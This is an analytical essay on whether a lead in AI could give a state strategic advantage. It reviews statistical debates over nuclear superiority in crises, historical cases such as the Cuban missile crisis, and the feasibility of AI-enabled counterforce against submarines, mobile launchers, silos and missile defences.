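Suppose a state believes that its attack has a 95 per cent chance of working, but there is a one-in-four chance that the rival has a secret countermeasure that would cut this to 10 per cent. The overall chance of success is then about 74 per cent. Under the earlier formula, an attacker needs a 90 per cent chance of success if the harm from failure would be nine times the gain from success, so this attacker would go ahead at 95 per cent but not at 74. If the harm would be no greater than the gain, it needs only a 50 per cent chance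 and will attack anyway. Doubt therefore strongly restrains a nuclear first strike, but only weakly restrains a cyber attack that the state expects to survive if it fails.

Fearon's model leads to a similar conclusion. In the last row of the table, each side thinks it has only a 40 per cent chance of winning, and the room for a settlement is three times as large as when they agree about the odds. Uncertainty therefore makes war less likely when it leaves both sides pessimistic about winning, although it makes war more likely when both are optimistic. The worst-case planning that Gardels expects gives governments a reason to build more weapons, but a state that believes the worst about its rival should be reluctant to fight it. The opacity argument therefore explains arms races better than it explains wars.

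The crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023 provide a little evidence that ignorance of a rival's AI makes people careful while they still have time to talk. The two groups made similar opening choices, but the players who had no estimate of the rival's AI made more diplomatic approaches in discussion and wanted each side to understand the other's AI better. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after conventional fighting has begun. The games were small, so their results are suggestive at most.

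Pruet and colleagues point out that a better understanding of the rival can also encourage adventurism if it makes a state confident of victory. They suggest that uncertainty about AI may have created a period of "false stability", in which governments do little because they do not know what to prepare for. A state that had held back out of doubt might act once it learned that it was far ahead.

Kissinger and his co-authors recommend some steps that do not require measuring the margin. According to Gardels, they want the leaders of rival powers to speak regularly and compare their doctrines, so that each side understands the other's motives and red lines. They also want the major powers to agree on ways to give leaders as much time as possible to decide in a crisis. With extra time, a government could check an alarming estimate before acting on it, even though it still would not know how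 far ahead or behind it was.

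## What nuclear crises show about the size of the margin

Nuclear-armed states confronted each other in about 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, and scholars know roughly how many warheads most of those states had at the time. No similar record exists for AI, so these crises are the best available evidence, though thin, on whether a larger margin helps a state get its way. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan, 2022) notes that statistical studies of the subject have produced conflicting results. Much of the disagreement comes from decisions about what to count.

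### Two studies from the same journal

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two studies that seemed to contradict each other. In one, Kroenig tested his theory that the state with less to lose in a nuclear war will accept more risk. He took 20 crises from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a widely used catalogue, and divided them into 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents. He entered each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. He counted a state as successful if it achieved its basic goals, and counted compromise, stalemate and defeat as failure. States with more warheads than their opponents succeeded more often, even after he allowed for conventional strength and for how states choose which crises to enter.

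In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied threats instead of crises, using more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state backed a demand on another with a military threat. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory, and because carrying out a nuclear threat would harm the state that made it far more than winning most demands would benefit it. Preble and Ruiz cite a starker result from the pair's 2017 book. Nuclear-armed states got their way in 16 per cent of attempts against targets without nuclear weapons, compared with 33 per cent for states that had no nuclear weapons themselves.

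| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | Two nuclear-armed opponents in a crisis | A demand backed by a military threat |
| Number of cases | 26 pairs, entered twice | More than 200 |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear-armed states against others |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in |

A state can achieve its goals in a crisis without demanding anything. In 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviet government denounced the operation, and Kroenig's data set records an American victory. But *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) points out that the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union conceded nothing. Sechser and Fuhrmann's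 own data set leaves out such cases, as well as successful deterrence, which is a large part of what governments want from nuclear weapons.

The threats did not have to mention nuclear weapons either. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann describe the belief they are testing, that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage even when nobody refers to it. Their result is evidence against that belief, but it is much weaker evidence about a crisis in which both sides have nuclear weapons and one has more. CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) suggests that both studies could therefore be right. Nuclear weapons might be poor tools of coercion in general, while superiority still helps in the rare crises between nuclear powers, where the risk of nuclear use is higher.

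The three scholars did not accept this compromise. In an online debate that spring, Kroenig (2013) called the results from the threats data "nothing short of bizarre", because in some calculations weaker states did better than stronger ones. He thought this proved the data were faulty. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that scholars should judge data by how they were collected, and that leaders of weak states often have good reasons to resist, such as protecting their reputations. They are right that a surprising result is no reason to discard data, but it can come from how cases enter a data set, and that problem affects both studies.

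### A second look at the 26 pairs

If a dataset already records that the United States defeated the Soviet Union in a crisis, entering the same crisis again as a Soviet loss adds no information. In an invented example, the superior side wins 17 of 26 contests. If superiority made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time. Counting every contest twice would turn the result into 34 of 52 and lower that figure to about 4 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold many researchers use for statistical significance.

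Kroenig knew about this problem and used a standard remedy, grouping related observations in the calculation. However, the draft paper *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) reports that a coding error had sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the grouping increased the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an estimate, by about 43 per cent.

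The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if superiority had no effect. It was 0.003 in Kroenig's original calculation. It rose to 0.039 with the correct groups, and to 0.072 once Higgins and colleagues also adjusted for the small number of groups. That is above 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance, even though they kept Kroenig's judgements about who won. (The text of their draft misprints 0.072 as 0.7198, but the chart has the right figure.)

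A p-value of 0.072 is close to 0.05 and does not show that superiority is useless, but it leaves the finding sensitive to small decisions about the data, such as how to treat allies. Kroenig's data set splits the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 into separate contests between the Soviet Union and each Western power. The Soviet Union won and had more warheads than Britain or France, so the crisis supplies four observations in favour of superiority. But Britain and France were under American protection, and the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that the crisis should count against superiority, and say that the effect disappears once they account for alliances.

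Higgins and colleagues also questioned seven of Kroenig's codings. For example, France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and according to the CIA Israel had none during the Six-Day War of 1967. To test how much these disputes mattered, they built hundreds of versions of the data set in which a computer chose at random between Kroenig's coding and theirs for each disputed entry, and they varied the odds. Once each revision had about a 5 per cent chance of being right, the effect of superiority was no longer statistically significant, even at the looser 10 per cent level. The p-value was already 7 per cent before any revisions, so small changes to the data were enough to raise it above 10 per cent.

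Their most serious objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the codings, is that in all but two observations the state with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces. Accounting for type of government removes even those exceptions, because no conventionally superior democracy had the smaller nuclear arsenal. A statistical model can still estimate a separate effect for nuclear superiority, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions because the historical cases needed for the comparison don't exist.

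An assured second-strike capability predicted success more consistently. States that had one won more often in nearly every version of the calculation, which fits the argument that superiority stops mattering once a rival can retaliate. Higgins and colleagues rightly call the finding tentative, because it comes from the same 26 pairs. For some effects, the plausible range ran from almost nothing to an increase of more than 80 percentage points in the chance of victory.

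### Testing every possible ratio

Most of these studies count a state as superior whether it has 1,001 warheads to its rival's 1,000 or 50 times as many as its rival. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, tried to separate such cases. They set a minimum ratio between the two arsenals, left out every pair of opponents below it, and compared how often the stronger and weaker sides won in the remaining pairs. Then they repeated the calculation for every possible minimum. Their data came from the ICB catalogue, which by then ran to 2010. Sukin summarises the results for the Carnegie Endowment.

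| Smallest gap that counts as superiority | Result |
|---|---|
| One extra warhead | The stronger side wins more often |
| 2 to 1 | The stronger side has no advantage |
| 18 to 1 | The weaker side deters its rival in 82% of cases |
| 50 to 1 | The stronger side always fails |

Kroenig's theory predicts the opposite pattern, in which a wider gap gives the superior side a larger advantage in resolve. A benefit appears only in crises between states with similar arsenals, where the number of warheads is unlikely to have decided the outcome, because a state with 1.1 times as many warheads as its rival can expect to suffer almost as much as its rival in a nuclear war.

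Fanlo and Sukin tested their result with six ways of coding the crises, and a large advantage did not help in any of them. They allow one arguable exception among the largest advantages, the Soviet Union's success against France over Berlin in 1961, which qualifies only if France counts as a nuclear power.

The results at 18 to 1 and 50 to 1 are much less reliable than they look. Every increase in the minimum ratio discards more crises, and there were few to begin with. Nine cases out of 11 would produce a figure of 82 per cent. If only four pairs met the 50 to 1 minimum, and the stronger side had a 40 per cent chance of winning each, it would lose all four about 13 per cent of the time.

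The pairs with the most unequal arsenals may also be unusual cases. In Kroenig's data, Israel appears only as an opponent of the Soviet Union, whose arsenal was vastly larger. Higgins and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the Soviet Union even considered using nuclear weapons against Israel in 1967. If much of the evidence on very unequal arsenals comes from pairs like this, the weaker side's success has little to do with its own nuclear weapons, and the United States was usually indirectly involved.

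### Disputes that never became crises

Fanlo and Sukin (2023) explain their result by what happens before a crisis. A state with a tiny arsenal risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so it will usually give in to a much stronger rival at the outset. It refuses only if giving in would also threaten its existence. So when a crisis does occur, the weaker side is desperate and will run higher risks than its opponent.

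This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the idea that a large margin is a disadvantage. Suppose a strong state presses a weak one in 100 disputes. In 80 of them the weak state has little at stake and concedes immediately, so nobody records a crisis. In the other 20 the weak state's survival is at stake, so it stands firm and wins 16. A researcher who studies only those 20 crises finds that the stronger side lost 80 per cent of them, although it got its way in 84 of the 100 disputes. That finding would be a poor reason for a state to give up superiority.

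If weak states avoid confronting much stronger ones, superior states should face fewer challenges. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested this with new data on strategic nuclear forces and found that a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis. That weakens the case that superiority has a large hidden benefit, at least where the weaker side would be the one to start the crisis. It does not rule out quiet concessions to a stronger state's demands, which would not appear in a list of crises.

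A stronger state may also demand more. If it raises its demands until the weaker side is about as likely to resist as to give in, its success rate will look ordinary even if it gains a lot. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that both camps have neglected this kind of selection. When states can opt out of a crisis, the pairs that stay in are well matched in commitment and capability. Nobody can predict the winner from what was known beforehand, and the outcome depends on the signals each side sends during the crisis. On this argument, the record would show little effect from superiority even if superiority was valuable.

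Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann all say that their results hold after they correct for selection. Such corrections depend on assumptions about disputes that never entered the data, so they cannot fully answer the objection. Sechser makes a similar argument against Kroenig in a review that Preble and Ruiz cite. He argues that if superiority decided crises and both sides knew the balance, the weaker side would concede and there would be no crises to study. He adds that the balance could not have decided the outcome if the two sides did not know it. This second claim goes too far, because leaders act on estimates, and a government that wrongly believes it is behind may still concede.

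### Cuba in October 1962

Both camps cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose communist government the United States had tried to overthrow the year before. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October. He considered bombing them but chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

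The Soviet Union had an estimated 3,350 warheads, and the United States had about eight times as many. That ratio understates the American advantage, because few Soviet weapons could reach the United States. If superiority ever gave a state confidence in a crisis between nuclear powers, it should have done so in this one.

Kennedy did not sound confident in the meetings he secretly recorded. "What difference does it make?" he asked on the first day of the crisis. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He believed there were about two dozen missiles in Cuba. According to Preble and Ruiz, he later told McNamara that those alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me".

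Others in the same meetings remembered it differently. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, said that American nuclear preponderance was essential and "what made the Russians back off". General Curtis LeMay said that superiority had emboldened American officials. But McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and four more of Kennedy's advisers wrote in Time in 1982 that superiority had not driven their decisions. Kroenig discounts their article because they were Democrats arguing against President Reagan's military build-up. Preble and Ruiz answer that Dillon was a Republican, yet Kroenig does not treat his memories with the same suspicion. Dillon also did not know about the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, so he thought the Soviet retreat was more one-sided than it was.

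The missile trade also affects the statistics. Kennedy thought any rational person would consider it "a very fair trade", while Bundy warned that it would destroy the allies' faith in American protection. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to offer it privately to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and insisted that it remain secret. Kroenig's data set records the crisis as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. A researcher who regards the settlement as a compromise would have to code the crisis as a failure for both sides, which would remove the most famous success of a state with nuclear superiority from the data.

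Preble and Ruiz conclude that superiority was irrelevant at the moment of greatest danger. Kennedy's words are good evidence against the idea that superiority makes a leader feel safe, but weaker evidence against Kroenig's theory, in which both leaders can be frightened as long as the weaker one is more so. Testing that theory requires knowing what Khrushchev feared. He had grave doubts by the last days of the crisis, and the historian Campbell Craig argues that both leaders then offered more than the other had demanded. In a handwritten note, Khrushchev claimed success because "we wrung a statement from America" that it would not invade Cuba, but he had just withdrawn his missiles and had every reason to describe the result that way.

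The location of the crisis also gave the United States a large conventional advantage. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, and the Soviet navy could not have broken the blockade or defended the island against an invasion. Khrushchev might have withdrawn for that reason even if the two nuclear arsenals had been equal. Higgins and colleagues found this overlap between nuclear and conventional advantage throughout the data.

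American superiority had also failed to prevent the crisis, and probably helped to cause it. Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to reduce the American lead, and he evidently thought the Soviet Union was so far behind that a dangerous gamble was justified. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the nuclear balance meant nothing to either side.

Kennedy did not know how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. The Soviet Union had about 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba when the blockade began, of which 95 to 100 were ready for use. About 80 were for short-range cruise missiles meant to repel an invasion. On 27 October, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. According to Preble and Ruiz, its captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer whose consent he needed, refused. America's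 eightfold lead in warheads made no difference to what happened on board. Schelling's theory of brinkmanship relies on this kind of risk, which neither government fully controls, but the American government did not know about the torpedo, so the risk could not have influenced its bargaining.

### The Ussuri River and Kashmir

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed 31 people. China had tested its first nuclear weapon only five years earlier and was badly outmatched. Fighting spread along the border, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats. In August, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. Chinese leaders took the threat more seriously after CIA director Richard Helms said publicly that Moscow had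 been asking foreign governments about such an attack. On 11 September, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

Kroenig counts the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis as a Soviet victory, because China had resisted negotiating until it feared a nuclear attack. The ICB catalogue counts it as a stalemate. Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island, and the two countries did not settle the border until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Preble and Ruiz say that the Soviet Union frightened China but did not compel it to do anything it was not already inclined to do. That seems too strong, since China's agreement to talk was a real concession and the serious fighting stopped. Still, the Soviet Union gained little despite its overwhelming nuclear advantage.

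The threats also made the situation more dangerous. China tested two nuclear devices in late September. In mid-October its leaders left Beijing, and it put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has ever done so, according to Preble and Ruiz. Soviet commanders had doubts about an attack. Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the General Staff, warned that a few nuclear weapons would hardly destroy a country as large as China, and that China would keep fighting.

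Nobody could be sure whether India or Pakistan had the superior nuclear arsenal. Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-administered Kashmir near Kargil in 1999, and India drove them out with conventional attacks and diplomatic help. American officials at the time suspected that Pakistan might be ahead in nuclear weapons. Estimates of India's arsenal over the following decade ranged from almost none to 90 weapons, and estimates of Pakistan's ranged from 24 to 90. Higgins and colleagues found that the simple correlation between superiority and victory in Kroenig's data was statistically significant only if India was counted as the superior side.

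South Asian Voices' *The Start of a New Race for Nuclear Superiority?* extends Kroenig's method to crises between India and Pakistan up to 2016. On its estimates, India had the larger potential arsenal until mid-2007 and won two of its four crises in that period. Pakistan had the larger one afterwards, but most later crises ended in stalemate or compromise, and India arguably won one in 2016. The sample is tiny, and the analysis does not control for other influences, but it does show that it has become hard to say who won. In 2019, India claimed to have killed 300 militants in an air strike at Balakot, while Pakistan's prime minister said the only casualties were ten trees. Both governments claimed victory again after four days of fighting in May 2025.

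### How much the record can bear

With only 26 pairs, the record could easily miss a moderate benefit from superiority. If each pair had been an independent contest with a clear winner, the superior side would have needed to win at least 19 for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With a 60 per cent chance of winning each contest, which would be a valuable advantage, it would reach 19 only about one time in eight. With a 75 per cent chance, it would do so about two times in three. The real pairs are less informative than this because several of them come from the same crisis.

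The record is harder to reconcile with a very large and reliable benefit from nuclear superiority. The United States was far ahead in 1961 and still did not get its way over Berlin, at least according to the catalogue's coding. The Soviet Union had an even larger lead over China in 1969 and obtained little more than negotiations. These cases are consistent with superiority helping on average, but not with it guaranteeing leverage. They do not identify a ratio at which superiority starts or stops mattering.

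There may be no such ratio. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that different crises follow different logics, so results should be expected to change with the choice of cases, codings and statistical models. If superiority helps in some kinds of crisis and is irrelevant in others, an average across all crises describes neither kind. Preble and Ruiz go further and object to treating crises as data at all, because the circumstances of 1962 will never recur. The same objection would make it difficult to learn anything from the case histories they prefer.

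Counting victories also leaves out the risks states took to win them. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) presents a mathematical model in which greater nuclear capability may win a state better terms in peace, but in some circumstances only by raising the risk of disaster. None of the crises ended in nuclear war, so data on them can show what states gained but not how close they came to disaster.

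### Warhead counts and AI

All of these studies start from warhead counts, and AI has no equivalent measure. By available estimates, the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962. Warheads are similar enough for that ratio to be meaningful, although it ignores accuracy, range and the ability to survive an attack. To repeat Fanlo and Sukin's test for AI, a researcher would first have to decide what to count, and the choice could change which state was ahead.

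The nuclear studies also depend on a fairly clear line between states that have the weapon and states that do not. Researchers disagree about France in 1961 and Israel in 1967, but they agree about almost all other cases. AI has no such line, because nearly every state can obtain some AI. A list of crises between "AI-armed" states would therefore have to include either almost all crises or only those between states above a level of AI capability chosen by the researcher.

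Arsenals also change slowly. Apart from the missiles in Cuba, the nuclear balance was practically the same on the last day of the Cuban crisis as on the first, so one number can describe the balance throughout. A software update could change a state's AI during a crisis of that length.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while states already use AI for spying, cyber attacks and choosing targets. In every crisis in the data, leaders bargained under the threat of a nuclear war that neither side wanted. States can use more AI during a crisis without ruining both sides, so a lead in AI could change what happens on the battlefield or in a rival's networks while the two sides are still negotiating. Nuclear crises provide little evidence about that kind of advantage. They are more relevant to the narrower case in which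 AI matters because it threatens a rival's nuclear forces, and in that case the finding about second-strike capability deserves more attention than any ratio of warheads.

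## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In past crises, a secure second-strike capability predicted success better than any count of warheads. A lead in AI would therefore matter most if it let a state deprive a rival of that capability. To do so, the state would have to complete five tasks almost at once. It would have to stop the rival from launching on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed). It would also have to find the rival's missile submarines, find its mobile launchers, destroy its silos and intercept any missiles that survived.

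### American, Russian and Chinese forces

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives most of the figures below, which are for January 2026. Kristensen and Korda are researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose public estimates of nuclear arsenals are widely used. The numbers of Russian missiles in silos and on trucks come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

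| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available to the armed forces | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Silo launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

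China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that President Xi Jinping would hand the warheads to the armed forces in normal times, because he has recently purged senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. A surprise attack might therefore face only a few dozen Chinese weapons ready to fire.

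The number of warheads that one missed submarine could fire also varies by country. An American submarine carries about 90 on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The FAS figures imply about 64 for a Russian submarine and 12 for a Chinese one.

An attacker who has to destroy every weapon needs to know how many there are, and past estimates have been poor. In 1999, American military intelligence projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. Russian forces have also been harder to count since February 2026, when New START expired. It was the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their long-range weapons to each other.

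### Accuracy and sensing since 2017

States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was weakening the first two protections. Accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and better sensors can find hidden weapons.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, applied this argument to AI in a June 2026 essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers. He adds that missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads. This might cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make such a strike easier for a leader to consider.

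Fears about missile accuracy are older than AI. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, describes a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

Some developments since 2017 favour the attacker. The United States plans to launch the first of a group of radar satellites in 2028, and its Golden Dome programme is meant to put missile interceptors in orbit. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia, and probably destroyed seven bombers of a type that carries nuclear missiles. Bombers parked at known bases are therefore vulnerable even to a state with no nuclear weapons.

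China's nuclear buildup has meanwhile increased the number of targets an attacker would have to hit. Its stockpile is now roughly three times the Pentagon's 2020 estimate, and it has built 320 silos in three new fields. Lieber and Press wrote when arsenals had been shrinking for decades, so the buildup weakens part of their case.

### Preventing launch on warning

A land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply, so they would have time to launch their silo-based missiles before the attack arrived. To prevent this, he suggests firing from submarines close to the rival's coast, since a missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

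Geography makes this difficult against China. Two of the three new silo fields are roughly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest coast, so an American submarine would have to fire from just offshore. Several submarines gathering there could alert China.

AI could also find flaws in the software behind radars, satellites and communications. Pimpale thinks an attacker might cause confusion and delay in a warning system, but does not expect one to take it over outright. However, the American command system alone has more than 150 separate parts, according to the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani and Winter-Levy, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, a depth that better AI does not help a warhead reach.

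If the attacker failed to delay the launch order, all of Russia's silos could fire together. They hold about 330 warheads, based on the FAS estimate of how Russia loads its missiles. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of delaying the order would still have a 10 per cent chance of facing all of them.

The defender's simplest response is to be ready to fire sooner. China is developing an early-warning system and has begun to load missiles into silos, and Kristensen and Korda think both are meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. Being ready to fire sooner also makes a false alarm more likely to start a war.

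### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and it bends and scatters on the way. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other.

AI might help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sensors. Hydrophones pick up sound, magnetic sensors detect steel hulls, and radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's slight surface wake. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would find a submarine only for a time, and that underwater drones would have to follow it.

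A brief sighting is of little use because the submarine keeps moving. Suppose, using invented figures, that it travels at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction and that one nuclear warhead destroys any submarine within 5 kilometres. The last column gives the minimum number of warheads needed to cover everywhere the submarine could be.

| Time since last detection | Distance it could have travelled | Area to cover | Warheads needed |
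|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 km | 314 km² | 4 |
| 6 hours | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 144 |
| 24 hours | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 2,304 |

A day after a submarine was last located, destroying it would take more warheads than the United States has deployed. If AI cut the time since the last known position from six hours to one, the attacker would need four warheads instead of 144. AI that improved tracking could therefore be very valuable, but the attacker would need a recent position for every submarine at the same moment.

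Specialists mostly doubt that this will happen soon. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, gave a real improvement, and that it was incremental. Stefanick (2025) says that hunting missile submarines is much harder than the everyday work of protecting ships from nearby submarines. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But an article from City St George's, University of London, argues that each gain in AI and computing power makes the ocean less of an obstacle to detection.

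These forecasts could be wrong if AI greatly speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old rate. The last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first patrol, and the navy could not redesign the hulls it had already built. One possible breakthrough is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which could make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea. But the sensors would still have to be deployed across tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

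Besides changing the hull, the defender can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, send out decoy drones, or order its crews to go deeper and more slowly. In the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well partly because they were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Russia and China now generally keep their missile submarines closer to home, where their own forces can interfere with an attacker's sensors.

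### Mobile launchers and silos

Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI because they are on the surface, where satellites can see them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say the United States probably has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China displays its launchers in parades, which gives an attacker pictures it can use to train software to recognise them. Radar satellites can also see through cloud and at night, when crews have traditionally moved the launchers.

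The attacker then has to hit the launcher before it leaves. A launcher that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour. If a warhead destroys launchers within 5 kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 25 warheads. If the warheads arrive after ten minutes instead, the number falls to about three. Roads restrict where a launcher can go, so the real search area is smaller, but doubling its speed still doubles the distance it can cover. Winter-Levy points out that making launchers drive faster does not require high technology.

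Other cheap remedies include tunnels, dummy trucks and netting over roads. China also benefits from uncertainty about which of its launchers are nuclear. It has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the FAS researchers assume that only about a third have a nuclear role. An attacker who could not tell which would have to destroy all 300. But in peacetime the launchers are usually in their garrisons, so the attacker would already know where to find most of them.

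Silos do not move, so an attacker does not have to search for them but does need accuracy and enough warheads. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads per silo would leave about 14 of China's 343 intact. If that chance is 95 per cent, fewer than one would survive on average. China has not filled all its new silos, but an attacker who did not know which were empty would have to strike them all.

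Aiming two warheads at every Chinese silo would use 686 of the roughly 1,370 warheads the United States has on ballistic missiles. Aiming two at every Russian silo would use another 252. That would leave about 430 for mobile launchers, submarines, bases and command posts in both countries. The United States could load more warheads from storage first, but Russia and China might notice.

A Chinese strike on the United States would be harder still. China has about 480 warheads for its intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, but it would need 800 to aim two at each of America's 400 missile silos. Better AI would remove that shortage only if it made Chinese missiles accurate enough to need just one warhead per silo. Even then, most of the American submarine force would survive.

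Small warheads would also do little against a target whose position the attacker knew only roughly. Pimpale's low-casualty strike is therefore plausible against silos, but it would need almost perfect tracking to work against moving launchers.

### Intercepting what survives

The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent. If it fires four at each incoming warhead, and the interceptors fail independently, it has a 96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. But it runs out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and a single Chinese submarine carries 12.

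Ground-based interceptors meet warheads in space, where lightweight decoys travel alongside the warheads and look much like them. AI could help tell the two apart, but it would have to learn from data that rivals have good reason to hide or falsify. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy note that a rival could distort its own missile tests to mislead software trained on them.

Interceptors in orbit could instead hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engine is still burning and before it releases decoys. But satellites keep moving round the Earth, so most of them are out of range at any moment. If an interceptor can reach a missile up to 500 kilometres away before the missile's engine stops, it covers about 1/650 of the Earth's surface. An evenly spread fleet would then need about 650 interceptors to have one in range on average. If the missile burns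 for half as long and the reach falls to 250 kilometres, the fleet has to be four times as large.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites a larger figure of more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably, and many times that for a modern missile that burns faster. The estimate appears to come from the American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defence. The attacker needs that many in orbit so that enough are always nearby, and it can use the rest against missiles launched elsewhere.

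If a rival fires ten such missiles from one area at once, the fleet must be roughly ten times as large. In his longer study, Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which by the same estimate could intercept about 62 Hwasong-18 missiles launched together. That might be enough for the 12 missiles on a Chinese submarine that had escaped, but not for a large field of silos.

Building the fleet would also give a rival time to respond. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous.

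A rival can also avoid missile defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials worry about American missile defences and conventional strikes. In 2018, President Putin announced a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Russia said the cruise missile flew 14,000 kilometres in a 2025 test, but earlier tests failed catastrophically and the missile is probably years from service. A desperate state could also try to smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country.

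### Pimpale's cost argument

In his AI Frontiers essay, Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's weapons spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side buying missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the advantage shifts to the side buying interceptors.

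This example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but the essay forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so neither side would have a cost advantage.

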